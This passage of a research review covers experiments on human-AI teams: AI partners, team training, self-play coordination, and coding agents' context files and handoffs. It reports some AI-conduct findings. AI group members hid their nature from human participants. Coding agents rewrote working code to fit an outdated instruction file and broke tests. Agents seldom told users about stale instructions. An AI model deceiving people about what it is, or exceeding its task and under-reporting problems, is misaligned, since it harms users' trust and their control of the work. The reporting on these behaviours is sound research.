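It is less clear that the feeling was useful. The computer produced its ranking by mechanically altering the student's own, for example by moving an item from second place to fifth, so a student who shifted towards that ranking was not showing better judgement. A shared evaluation seems to make people more open to a machine whether or not the machine is right.

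### A person or an AI agent as partner

The computer of 1996 could only display prepared text, but Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested a partner that could do most of the work itself. In October 2024 they randomly assigned 2,234 people in the United States to work with another person or with an agent based on GPT-4o, without telling them which. Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many good advertisements as they could for a think tank's annual report. They sent messages, wrote text and chose or generated pictures in a shared workspace. The agent could do all of this but could not submit an ad.

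The teams produced 11,024 ads. People with an AI partner submitted about 5.8 ads each, 50 per cent more than the 3.9 submitted by each person in a human pair. That comparison counts only the humans in each team. Human pairs submitted more ads per team, 7.6 against 5.8. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it cannot show how much the agent added to what one person would have done. Both members of a human pair also had to confirm each submission, which may have slowed them down.

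Raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their pictures 0.14 points lower. The human-AI teams' ads were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where the ads appeared 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in how often people clicked on their ads, what each click cost or how long people spent reading the report.

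Participants sent 56 per cent more messages to an AI partner than to a human one. The share of messages about the task was 9 percentage points higher with an AI partner, and the share of personal messages, which built rapport or expressed feelings, was 11 points lower. In one human pair, a member apologised for fetching coffee and the other told her not to worry. A typical message to an AI partner asked for a picture of a professional-looking person at a desk. AI partners wrote 58 per cent of the text in their teams, compared with 50 per cent for human partners.

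The experiment assigned partners at random, so these differences were due to the type of partner. It does not show which feature of the agent was responsible. It could have been the agent's speed, its writing skill or most people realising that it was an AI.

### Does it pay to be friendly?

Ju and Aral also examined whether people's results varied with their share of personal or task messages. They did not assign participants to chat or to stick to the task, so these findings are only correlations. The table uses their estimates to compare people whose share of either type differed by 10 percentage points.

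| Difference in results | More personal talk, human pairs | More personal talk, AI partner | More task talk, human pairs | More task talk, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads submitted per person | +0.42 | −0.06 | −0.42 | +0.05 |
| Rating of the text (1 to 7) | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Rating of the pictures (1 to 7) | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.02 |

In all-human teams, more personal talk went with more ads, while in teams with an AI partner it went with slightly worse text and pictures. In their abstract, Ju and Aral also describe these teams as less productive, but by a rough calculation the difference of 0.06 ads could easily be due to chance. The pattern for task talk is nearly the reverse, but this is not an independent result, because most messages were either personal or about the task. The differences in quality are only a few hundredths of a point.

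Critics of the word "teammate" would expect this pattern if rapport works through obligation. A person may work harder for someone who has been kind to her, but this wouldn't apply to GPT-4o. The pattern could also have other causes. Two people who are making good progress may have time to joke. Someone who makes small talk with an agent may be less interested in the task, or may not have worked out what the agent can do. Ju and Aral call the analysis correlational, although their abstract says that personal talk "improved" productivity in human pairs. An experiment could test whether personal talk affects productivity by telling some people to chat with their partner and others to keep to the task.

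Ju and Aral found no significant link between task talk and the variety of teams' ads. Task-focused human-AI teams may therefore have made ads as alike as those of other human-AI teams, so the estimates don't support Ju and Aral's further claim that task-focused teams avoided the loss of variety.

Some friendly remarks may matter because they show what the agent does well. After people praised the agent's writing or pictures, its share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points over the next few minutes. Praise between people had no significant effect of this kind. People probably praised the agent when they found something it did well, and then gave it more of that work.

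### Words that people pick up from an AI system

Even if rapport with an AI system does little to improve the work, the system may affect the people around it. In one of two experiments by Riedl and colleagues, 97 people on a US campus answered five customer complaints using ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to be either warm and empathetic or formal. The warm version often used words like "sorry", and the formal one words like "regarding". Each participant then spent about five minutes face to face with an interviewer who did not know which version they had used.

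The researchers counted how many words in each of a person's utterances had also appeared in that person's session with ChatGPT. The average was 3.00, compared with 2.79 when they repeated the count with the session of someone who had used the other version. The difference, about one extra word in every five utterances, is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The topic cannot explain it, because both groups had answered the same complaints.

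The interviewer asked how a customer service team should handle complaints, so ChatGPT's style may have affected how people would explain the job to colleagues. But reusing a word is weak evidence that a person thinks differently, and the interview took place in the same session as the task.

In the other experiment, 20 teams of three or four people worked on a puzzle by video call while a voice called the "Puzzle Master" gave recorded hints. The hints were helpful or unhelpful, and the voice was either a professional actor's or a robotic one. After a hint, teams talked more about its subject. They also used its terms for the main parts of the puzzle more often, by 6 percentage points overall and by 15 when the hints were helpful and the voice was human. Yet 77 per cent of participants did not consider the Puzzle Master part of their team.

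Unhelpful hints seemed to have opposite effects on cohesion depending on the voice. With the robotic voice, members' pronouns suggested a close-knit team, perhaps because they had united against an unhelpful machine. With the human voice, they rarely said "we". This evidence is thin because each condition had only five teams and the researchers compared total pronoun counts, so one unusual team could have produced the pattern. Every team also had a Puzzle Master, so the experiment cannot show how cohesive they would have been without one.

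Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably influence people's language in much the same way. An AI system can therefore affect a team's conversation without anyone treating it as a colleague. The practical difference is that a manager can read and correct an instruction sheet before handing it out, but cannot check everything a language model will write.

### When the AI member talks most

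An agent can affect a team more directly by taking up most of the conversation. In July 2026, Nixon and colleagues published a comparison of 16 teams of two students and an AI member with 17 teams of three students. Each team had 18 minutes of text chat to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue, according to Graffius (2026) in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*. The AI member, "Clever Lamarr", ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model from 2025, and kept the same personality throughout.

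Clever Lamarr, the AI member, wrote more than anyone else on its teams but contributed the least new information. Its human teammates responded less to one another than students in all-human teams did, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. The more the AI dominated the conversation, the less valued they felt. The change in communication appeared almost at once.

The comparison has a built-in problem because a student in an all-human team has two other people to answer, while a student in a mixed team has only one. If she divides her replies evenly, half go to the AI however well it behaves. Nixon and colleagues used per-student measures to reduce this problem, but the mixed teams still had one fewer person, as Graffius, a consultant who sells advice on human-AI teams, points out. Nixon and colleagues also did not vary how much the AI talked, so its dominance may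 not be what made students feel less valued. The study lacked a strong measure of decision quality, so it is unclear whether the teams' work suffered.

A fairer test would add teams with a talkative third student, and teams with an AI member that spoke only when it had something new to add. People may cause the same problem as software. In the spacecraft experiment by Qin and colleagues, the person posing as the AI agent Alice spoke more often and for longer than the rest of the team. AI also does not always make work less pleasant. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports more positive emotions among the Procter & Gamble professionals who used AI.

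### Personalities that nobody disclosed

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, varied the personality of AI members without telling people that any were present. They placed 905 people in groups of three, some of which included one or two AI members, to talk by text for ten minutes. The groups ranked objects by their usefulness for surviving extreme cold, discussed a moral dilemma about a self-driving car or invented a film plot. Every member appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. Supportive AI members encouraged people and looked for agreement, while contrarian ones questioned and objected. Both kinds wrote casually, made occasional mistakes and paused for irregular periods.

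Afterwards, people correctly identified 31 per cent of the AI members. They also labelled 28 per cent of their human teammates as AI, so they could barely tell the difference. The table compares groups with AI members to all-human groups, in standard deviations.

| Group | Psychological safety | Quality of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, one contrarian AI | −0.67 | −0.86 |
| Two people, one supportive AI | No significant difference | +0.59 |
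| One person, two contrarian AIs | −0.88 | No significant difference |

People felt less safe with contrarian members, regardless of how well they could spot AI. The raters who judged the discussions did not know which groups contained AI members, but they apparently scored whole conversations, so the ratings may partly reflect the AI members' own messages.

People in the groups that felt less safe did not learn less. In the survival task, everyone ranked the objects alone before and after the discussion. Those who had worked with another person and a contrarian AI member improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. Disagreement may have made them think harder, but people with two supportive AI members also improved more, by 0.62. The task was based on a classic exercise with an expert answer, so the gains may reflect the language model's ability to give that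 answer. There was no such gain with the film plots or moral arguments.

Yan and colleagues also measured the emotional tone and other features of the AI members' language. Contrarian members used more negative and moralising words, but the measured features explained little of the fall in psychological safety. If the constant disagreement itself caused the fall, politer phrasing would not prevent it.

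### Choosing a name, a voice and a manner

The experiment by Nass and colleagues gives designers little reason to expect much from a team label alone. None of these studies tested a personal name separately from an agent's other features. But a name like "Route planner", unlike "Stuart", can remind people with every message that the writer is software.

There is even less evidence about voices. Riedl and colleagues estimated that teams picked up the human voice's terms for the main parts of the puzzle even when its hints were unhelpful, but did not pick up the robotic voice's terms. Five teams per condition are too few to be conclusive. Until someone repeats the experiment with more teams, a plainly synthetic voice seems safer for a system that is often wrong, especially since people are slow to lose trust in humanlike partners that make mistakes.

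How an agent talks to a team should probably depend on what the team is doing. An agent that always agrees will not catch mistakes, but constant objections may discourage people from speaking. A designer could have the agent object only after the team has reached a provisional decision and before the team acts on it. Members would then know that the criticism was part of the procedure, not an attack on whoever spoke last. Designers could also limit how much an agent writes so that people can answer one another. Both ideas are plausible, but these experiments did not test either.

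Designers cannot rely on people to notice that a team member is an AI system. Ju and Aral report that 94.5 per cent of people with an AI partner recognised it, though this figure includes anyone who chose the midpoint of the scale. Their agent inserted whole blocks of text at once, whereas the AI members in the groups of three imitated human timing and mistakes. Whether people recognise an agent therefore depends heavily on how designers make it behave.

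Telling people that their teammate is an AI may have both drawbacks and benefits. Yan and colleagues cite research in which people who suspected that AI had written a message were less satisfied, even when communication had improved. In Ju and Aral's study, people who recognised that their partner was an AI agent kept more to the task, but this may be because they were more used to AI. Ju and Aral recommend an experiment in which everyone works with the same agent but only some people are told that it is AI.

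Hiding which member is AI can also harm the human members. People in Yan's groups mistook more than a quarter of their human teammates for AI. Being asked at the end who was human and who was AI may have prompted some of those doubts. Still, someone who thinks a colleague is a program may find it easier to ignore her objections or be rude to her. If the team knows which member is AI, nobody has to guess about the others.

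## Can people and AI systems be trained to work together?

Training improves human teams, and the evidence for this is stronger than for most findings about teamwork because much of it comes from controlled trials. In experiments from the 2010s, similar methods also helped people work with robots, although the tasks were simple. The AI system needs the right kind of practice too, because an agent that has only worked with copies of itself can do very well with them and badly with people. When a company replaces the system every few months, some of what people learned about the old version is lost.

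### Four ways to train a team

Cross-training teaches team members about one another's jobs. An instructor can describe a colleague's job, let members watch it, or have them do it for a while. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) report in *Human-robot cross-training* that, of these methods, studies of human teams link swapping jobs most strongly to better performance. For example, a photographer who has spent an hour in the pilot's seat knows how long a turn takes, and so how early to ask for one. The method gets harder as teams grow. Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017) point out in *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams* that people cannot realistically learn many very different jobs and may get worse at their own while they try.

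Perturbation training keeps members in their own jobs but disrupts their routine. An instructor might cut the link between the navigator and the pilot halfway through a mission, so the navigator has to send the target's altitude to the pilot through the photographer. The crew practises finding a new way to coordinate, which should help when something else goes wrong. Procedural training instead repeats the standard routine until the crew can do it fluently. The National Academies committee notes that it is common in work where departing from the protocol can have serious consequences.

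In a briefing, team members meet before they start work to agree on the goal, who will do what, and what to do if the plan fails. Kotalwar's simulated teams held a kind of briefing when they wrote down who knew what before starting work.

Teams hold an after-action review, or debrief, when the work is over. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, lists the main questions for a review: what the team expected to happen, what did happen, what went well and why, and what the team could improve and how. For example, an ambulance crew might have expected to reach a patient in nine minutes but taken sixteen because the route planner sent them through the Saturday street market. The review would trace the delay to a road closure that nobody had entered in the planner, and the team could decide who will enter it next week.

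### What the trials found

Teams that hold good briefings may get good results simply because able people are good at both briefings and the task itself. If researchers choose at random which teams to train, the trained and untrained groups should be about equally able, so a difference in results is probably due to the training.

*The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) pooled 72 training programmes with 8,439 participants. It included only studies with an untrained comparison group and left out programmes that also taught technical skills. Training raised team performance by an average of 0.92 standard deviations, or 0.58 without five extreme results, one of which was almost six standard deviations. At an effect of 0.58, a trained team picked at random would beat an untrained one about 66 per cent of the time,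 if performance follows a normal distribution. Training improved teamwork itself by 0.68 standard deviations, or 0.55 without two extreme results.

| Type of training | Effect on teamwork (number of programmes) | Effect on performance (number of programmes) |
|---|---|---|
| Lectures | 0.19 (4), not significant | 0.41 (4) |
| Workshops | 0.50 (18) | 0.55 (24) |
| Simulation | 0.78 (11) | 0.57 (7) |
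| Briefings and reviews during real work | 0.64 (4) | 0.69 (10) |

The differences between the four types could be due to chance. Training improved objective measures of performance (0.61) about as much as it improved observers' ratings (0.56). In the correlational studies, team cognition had a clearly weaker link with objective results than with ratings.

McEwan and colleagues required studies to have a comparison group but not random assignment, so in some studies the trained teams may have been better from the start. Of the 45 performance results left after they removed the extreme ones, 25 came from laboratory experiments, 3 from industry and 2 from healthcare. They also counted Green's study separately from Entin and Serfaty's, although both come from the same Navy experiment. Some teams may therefore appear twice, but this would hardly change the average.

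Salas, DiazGranados and colleagues (2008) earlier pooled 93 results from 2,650 teams in *Does Team Training Improve Team Performance?* Grote and Kozlowski report its correlations with training as .42 for team cognition, .35 for members' attitudes and feelings, .44 for team process and .39 for performance. With equal numbers of trained and untrained teams, a correlation of .39 corresponds to a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations between them. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.58, partly because it includes a correction for imprecise measurement. McEwan and colleagues also say that seven of the eight earlier meta-analyses they found mixed controlled and uncontrolled studies.

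*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2020) found that these reviews produced an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations across 61 studies. That figure combines attitudes, knowledge, teamwork and performance. The effects had a standard deviation of 0.83, more than the average, so some reviews probably achieved little. An earlier, smaller analysis, *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013), estimated an improvement of 0.67 standard deviations in task performance alone.

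Reviews worked better when the team had an objective record of events, such as a video, and teams did best when they led their own reviews. QIC-WD tells managers that the amount of structure doesn't matter. Keiser and Arthur found that this was true in healthcare, but that highly structured reviews worked better in the military.

These trials are good evidence that training helps, but weaker evidence of why. *Testing three team training strategies in intact teams* (2007) compared the contributions of cross-training, guided self-correction (a form of after-action review) and coordination and adaptation training. Coordination and adaptation training, which teaches teams to change how they coordinate and to manage with fewer messages, seemed to contribute most.

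Nearly all this training was for all-human teams. In 2022 the National Academies committee found plenty of material for training such teams but none specifically for human-AI teams.

### Swapping jobs with a robot

Nikolaidis and Shah tried cross-training with 36 people at MIT and an industrial robot called Abbie. Each person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. Some people wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as it was in place, while others preferred to place all three first. The researchers deliberately started the robot with a plan that did not match the person's preference.

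Training could change two parts of the robot's model of the job. One was a set of probabilities for what the person would do next in each situation, and the other was a set of rewards that determined what the robot would do.

The pairs trained in a virtual workshop. In some rounds they kept their normal jobs, and the robot updated its probabilities by counting what the person did. For example, it might start as if it had already seen the person begin five times on the left and five times on the right. If the person then begins on the left three times in a row, the estimate for "left" rises from 50 to 62 per cent (8 out of 13). In the other rounds they swapped jobs. The person drilled, and the robot raised the reward for each drilling action the person chose, then worked out a new plan.

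People in the comparison group rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad instead of swapping roles with it, and the robot learned from the ratings. Afterwards, everyone did the job with the real robot.

| Result | Swapped jobs | Rated the robot's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's planned actions that matched what the person wanted | 96% | 75% |
| Agreement that "Abbie is trustworthy" (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.00 |
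| Time when both were moving | 5.4 seconds | 3.2 seconds |
| Time the person spent waiting | 7.2 seconds | 10.2 seconds |
| Time the robot spent waiting | 4.6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

All these differences were statistically significant, but the last three rows cover only the 20 people who liked to place the next screw while the robot drilled. By Nikolaidis and Shah's averages, people who swapped jobs waited 29 per cent less than the comparison group. They report the reduction as 41 per cent, which is how much longer the comparison group waited. They did not compare how fast the pairs finished, because that depended mostly on how each person liked to work.

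The swap may not have worked as it does between people. When two people swap jobs, each is supposed to learn what the other's job demands. Here, the person simply showed the robot exactly which action they wanted. People in the other group could tell the robot only that an action was bad, so it had to guess a better one. The two groups' robots also used different learning algorithms. It would be useful to add a third group who just told the robot their preferred order. If the robot worked as smoothly with them, swapping jobs would have added nothing.

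The task was also tiny. Each of the three positions could be empty, filled or drilled, which gives 27 possible situations. With 20 positions there would be about 3.5 billion, far too many for a person and a robot to practise one by one.

Fully swapping roles makes no sense for many AI systems. A dispatcher, for example, cannot compare hundreds of ambulance routes in a second. But she could plan a few routes by hand while the planning software tries to predict her choices. Its wrong predictions might reveal that she avoids the market street on Saturdays.

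### Practice with disruptions

In *Training adaptive teams* (2010), Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen compared perturbation training with cross-training and procedural training in a drone simulator. Twenty-six crews flew nine missions each, three of which tested how they handled new situations. Crews with perturbation training did significantly better than the others in two of these tests. Cross-trained crews had the highest average in one, and crews with procedural training adapted worst.

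Cross-training also significantly increased members' shared knowledge of their teamwork, but perturbation training seemed to prepare crews better for surprises. This fits Cooke's theory of interactive team cognition. The comparison is imprecise because only about nine crews were trained with each method.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues turned the idea into a method for robots. The person and the robot practise several variants of a task, and the robot keeps a strategy for each. When they meet a new variant, the robot adapts the stored strategies that seem most relevant instead of learning from scratch. The two also exchange information as they choose their actions.

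One test involved 36 pairs, each made up of a person and a simulated robot. Pairs that had practised with variants of a task scored significantly higher than pairs that had received procedural training when the new variant was most unlike their last training task. Varied practice should help most in those cases, but the result doesn't show an advantage on every new task. Another 12 people trained in simulation and then worked effectively with a physical robot that took spoken commands. If that holds more widely, companies could train people without using an expensive machine.

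The National Academies committee suggested a related use, in which people train with an AI system that is sometimes wrong so that they are ready when it fails. An instructor could give the route planner hours-old traffic data in one out of five exercises and measure how long the dispatcher takes to notice.

### Why an agent that trains with itself can fail with people

In these robot experiments, the person and the machine learned together. Many game-playing agents have instead learned by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. Self-play works well in chess because a strategy that holds up against the strongest opponent will also hold up against a weak one. But in joint work, whether a move is good depends on what the partner does.

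Imagine two cooks at opposite ends of a long counter, each of whom needs to get to the other end. If both walk clockwise, they pass on opposite sides of the counter. If both walk anticlockwise, that works just as well. If they choose different directions, they meet in the same narrow passage and the soup burns. An agent that trains with a copy of itself might learn like this:

1. It begins by choosing almost at random, and happens to go clockwise 52 per cent of the time.
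2. Its partner is a copy, so the partner also goes clockwise 52 per cent of the time. Going clockwise therefore succeeds in 52 per cent of attempts and going anticlockwise in 48 per cent.
3. Training makes the more successful choice a little more common, say 55 per cent. The copy changes too, so going clockwise now succeeds 55 per cent of the time.
4. The advantage keeps growing until both always go clockwise and never collide.

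A second agent that happened to start at 48 per cent would end up always going anticlockwise, also with a perfect score. If the two agents were paired, they would collide every time, because each has learned an arbitrary convention that works only with partners who follow the same one. If 70 per cent of people go anticlockwise, the first agent will succeed with only the remaining 30 per cent unless the others adapt. The developer could not detect this problem from the agent's training score.

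In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll and colleagues (2019) built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players put onions in pots and deliver soup in cramped kitchens. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with each other but much worse with people. OpenAI Five had the same weakness in *Dota 2*.

### Practice with people, or with many kinds of partner

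As a remedy, Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and used that model as the practice partner for a new agent. Overall, the new agent did better with real people than the self-play agents did. But the method needs recordings of people doing the job, and the agent can learn to rely on the model's errors in imitating them.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to work with people without using recordings of human play. They first trained self-play agents separately, so that they would develop different habits, and kept early versions of each as stand-ins for less skilled partners. They then trained a new agent with all of these partners. It scored higher with people than agents trained by self-play or with a model of human players, and people preferred working with it.

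The example of the two cooks shows why varied practice partners can help. If half of an agent's partners go clockwise and half anticlockwise, an agent that always goes the same way succeeds only half the time. It can do better only by watching its partner's first step and matching it. That habit would also work with people, even though the agent never trained with them.

Later researchers questioned how far private conventions explain the original failures. An agent that always passes its copy on the far side of the counter never finds another cook in its way. When it meets a person there, it may get stuck because it has never practised stepping aside. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler and colleagues (2025) expanded self-play training to include situations that an unfamiliar partner might cause. Agents that had trained separately could then work together. The researchers concluded that most of the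 failures in *Overcooked* came from a lack of experience with such situations, and they designed a new version of the game in which the players have different information. The earlier results are therefore better evidence for the value of broad practice than for the idea that agents get stuck in private conventions.

Broad practice may not require many partners. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, had agents practise with a single partner in a vast range of computer-generated kitchens. These agents worked better with people than agents trained by competing methods did. Their method resembles perturbation training because the task keeps changing, so a fixed routine stops working.

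Language models pick up many human conventions because they learn from text that people wrote. In *LLM-Coordination* (2025), Agashe and colleagues found that language-model agents coped well with unfamiliar partners, unlike agents trained by self-play. The language-model agents did worse on tasks that required them to work out what a partner believed or intended. Those models are now several generations old, so this weakness may have shrunk.

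### What carries over to the next version

Team training normally assumes that colleagues stay much the same. An AI system, however, may change overnight, and even an update that makes it more accurate can make the team perform worse if people keep their old habits. The National Academies committee listed the need to keep reassessing training as a research gap.

Whether training is worthwhile depends partly on how long a version of the AI system stays in use. Suppose a dispatcher spends four hours learning how a particular route planner behaves, and this saves her ten minutes every working day. She needs to use that version for 24 working days to recover the time.

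| How long the version lasts | Time saved | Result after four hours of training | Result after two hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks (20 working days) | 3 h 20 min | Loses 40 min | Gains 1 h 20 min |
| Three months (63 working days) | 10 h 30 min | Gains 6 h 30 min | Gains 8 h 30 min |

In the last column, half of what she learned about the old version still holds, so she needs only two hours to learn the new one. With frequent updates, training saves more time than it takes only if a good part of it carries over. One wrong route could also matter more than all the minutes saved.

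Knowing how to check a route, or how to carry on when the planner fails, should remain useful after the planner is updated, whereas a list of the streets where it goes wrong may be out of date. Perturbation training aims to build these more lasting skills. Drone crews whose members had changed partners adapted better to surprises than crews that had stayed together. Those crews were made up of people, however, and a new pilot may differ less from the old one than a new AI system does from the one it replaces.

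The machine can also lose what it learned in training. Abbie stored what it had learned about a person as a table of probabilities and rewards, which a developer could copy into a new robot that used the same format. If a system stores what it learned about a team in a neural network, replacing the network erases that knowledge, and the new version has to learn the team's habits again.

After-action reviews are probably the easiest method to repeat with each update. They don't need a simulator, and an AI system's log can provide the kind of objective record that made reviews more effective in human teams. A team could go through the new version's mistakes after its first week of use.

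Researchers could test whether varied practice prepares people for updates to an AI system. One group would train with one version, and another would spend the same total time training with three. Both would then work with a version that neither had seen. The researchers should also test both groups on the version the first group knows, because people who trained with several versions may do worse before an update.

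## What keeps people and AI agents coordinated over long projects?

People and AI agents stay coordinated over a long project only if they keep checking that they still understand the work the same way. Written notes save agents effort, but agents follow notes that are out of date. When several agents share a job, putting one of them in charge of the overall result has often helped, though not on every task.

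Most experiments on human-AI teams last about an hour, with every member present. Agents now work for hours or days without contact with a person, and people often run several at once. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports that 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents in parallel found it a burden to coordinate and monitor them. After an interruption, the developers had to work out where each session stood.

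### Fitting contributions together

Researchers in cooperative work have long studied people who share a job but are rarely in the same place at the same time. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, applies ideas from this research to AI agents.

Articulation work is the effort of fitting people's contributions together. Suppose a dispatcher plans to move two ambulances to the north of the city at six o'clock, but a football match in the south goes to extra time. Somebody has to notice that the plan on the screen no longer makes sense, tell the crews and agree on a new time. A more detailed plan would not remove this work, because people have to interpret any plan in light of what is happening.

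Awareness means knowing enough about what others are doing to fit one's own work to theirs. Sharing and reading information both take effort, so people have to choose what to share and with whom.

In a handoff, one person passes unfinished work to another. A night dispatcher can see what is happening from a list of open calls, but she also needs to know why her colleague is holding one ambulance back. Lindley and colleagues saw this problem in a scientific team that used agents. When members passed on code and analyses that agents had written, they often described the work but left out the reasons another person would need to continue it.

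### When the plan stays the same and its meaning changes

According to Lindley and colleagues, articulation work matters even more with agents, because agents act on written goals and plans without having the conversations in which people question them. An agent may find a plan in a shared folder long after the team has changed its mind. Whoever uses the plan therefore needs to know whether it is current, whether everyone accepts it and whether later work has replaced it.

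They describe a four-stage cycle of build, act, drift and rebuild. One of their cases is a machine-learning research team. Seven of its members took part in a study from February to June 2026.

1. Build: the team agrees on objectives every quarter and writes them down. Every two weeks it makes shorter-term commitments.
2. Act: members work separately, and some of them use agents to generate code and analyses.
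3. Drift: members believe they are pursuing the same objective but come to have slightly different ideas of the priorities, the next steps or what would count as success. Agents make this worse by producing more than any one person can follow. Nobody openly disagrees, so the team often doesn't notice until the next meeting.
4. Rebuild: at review meetings, members reconstruct what happened and settle on a common interpretation again. They rarely record why they decided something, so anyone who misses a meeting has to ask.

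Not all drift needs repair. Lindley and colleagues suggest rebuilding at "consequential moments", when someone is about to rely on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. A handoff is one example.

Nobody has tested this framework. Lindley and colleagues developed it from three cases, one of which is their own working environment. Its four stages would also fit almost any team that holds meetings. A useful test would check whether the framework can predict which differences in understanding will cause trouble, though the researchers acknowledge that this is hard to judge.

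### Do written instructions help agents?

Researchers can use coding agents to test one part of this problem, because many software projects now keep a context file. This is a text file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that an agent reads at the start of every session. It typically describes the project, its conventions and how to run its tests.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents, running on models from 2025, on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from lesser-known ones. Context files that the agents had generated lowered the success rate by 0.5 per cent on the popular projects and 2 per cent on the lesser-known ones. Only the lesser-known projects had context files written by developers, and these raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers'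 files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised costs by 20 and 23 per cent, and developers' files by up to 19 per cent.

The agents acted on the files' instructions. They ran more tests, read more code and used the tools that the files recommended, which explains the extra cost. But descriptions of how a project was organised did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

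*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness with newer models, but with at most 17 tasks, the study could easily have missed a large effect. One project's file did contain something an agent could not easily guess, a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full set about 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and took roughly a quarter less time to finish. These results come from only five tasks and could be due to chance.

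These experiments tested one agent on one task at a time, so they do not show whether a context file keeps several people and agents consistent over months. An agent could pass every test while ignoring a convention that its colleagues rely on.

### Instructions that go out of date

Developers often don't change context files after writing them. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a survey of 441 company projects in which developers had never modified 73.8 per cent of such files.

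Xu and Wu built 40 small projects to see what agents do with an outdated file. In each project, the file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might call for simple print statements to report problems when the team had moved to a logging system. Two agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, each added a feature to every project. They followed the outdated file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

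Xu and Wu attribute this to the model receiving the file as an instruction and the code as information from a tool. Developers train models to give instructions priority over such information so that text hidden in a web page or document cannot redirect them. When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instructions saying that existing code takes precedence, agents followed the code in 91.4 per cent of choices. But the file was always the outdated source in this experiment. If the file is right and the code contains an old mistake, an agent that follows the added sentence would copy the mistake.

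An outdated instruction can also waste effort without affecting the result. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) compared leaving, correcting and deleting three outdated lines from open-source projects in 732 runs. One line gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs but fixed the bug in 79. In 19 of 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests.

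Agents usually found the right location within a few steps. Across the three cases, they used an outdated location in 133 runs but told the user about the outdated line in only 21, and they never corrected the file. Their task was only to fix a bug, so leaving the line alone broke no instruction. But correcting it would have been useful articulation work, because each agent rebuilt its own understanding and left the next one to run into the same problem.

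### Handing over unfinished work

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested written handoffs by interrupting a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks. A second agent then took over the partly changed files, with or without a record of what the first had done. The researchers repeated this with three small open models as the second agent. The table compares each kind of record with receiving the files alone.

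| Record the second agent received | Reduction in steps | Change in share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log | 57–59% | +6 to +15 percentage points |
| Free-form summary | 30–46% | +2 to +9 points |
| Note with fixed headings | 20–44% | +1 to +11 points |

All three kinds of record saved the second agent work, because it did not have to rediscover what the first had changed and tested. It was less certain whether the records helped solve more tasks, and the shorter notes produced a significant gain with only one of the three models.

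Passing on a complete log is not always best. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a weaker and a stronger model take over from each other partway through coding tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Handoff | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Handoff with files and complete log | Handoff with files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger, Claude | 60.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
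| Weaker to stronger, GPT | 58.7 | 83.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Stronger to weaker, Claude | 54.6 | 75.8 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| Stronger to weaker, GPT | 63.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 75.4 |

The weaker models benefited from the stronger models' logs, but the stronger models did better without the weaker models' logs. One explanation is that a model given a log full of mistakes repeats them. With the Claude models, discarding the weaker model's work and starting again solved more tasks and cost less than continuing from its log.

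These experiments don't show whether a person taking over from an agent would face the same choice. Unlike a model, she cannot read a log of several hundred steps in a few seconds, and she may know things about the project that neither model does.

### When anyone could check and nobody does

A person who sees a problem is less likely to act if other people could act instead. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané called this diffusion of responsibility in a 1968 paper about bystanders in emergencies. Each bystander may assume that somebody else has called an ambulance, and any blame for not calling would be shared.

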